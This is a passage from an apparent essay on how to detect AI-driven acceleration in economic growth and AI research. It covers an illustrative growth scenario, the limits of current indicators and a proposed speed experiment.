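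Delays make the models even harder to tell apart. A study that ended when developers at He's company first used AI would have found a gain of 12%, while one that ended nine months later might have found a doubling. As an illustration, if AI added 0.05 percentage points to world growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.4 points in 2029, about the size of the latest yearly change in growth, and 3.2 points in 2032. Growth would pass 30% in 2036. If AI's contribution instead stopped rising at 0.2 points in 2028, the two paths would be identical until then and hard to tell apart in growth statistics before 2030.

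Data on AI research should show any acceleration earlier, since AI research could speed up first. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available indicators as too patchy to measure this acceleration and too dependent on what companies choose to release. Reports on how fast each company would progress with its staff and chips held constant would be more useful than further figures on the share of code that AI writes.

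Serial speed should be tested separately, because newer models have differed from older ones in quality and price as well as speed. Researchers could adapt METR's comparison of two models by giving one group a model at its normal speed and another group the same model running several times faster, at the same price per token, and measuring how much sooner the second group finishes. On a task like the training script, where people wait for both the model and each test run, the result would show how much of the time was spent on the model's thinking.
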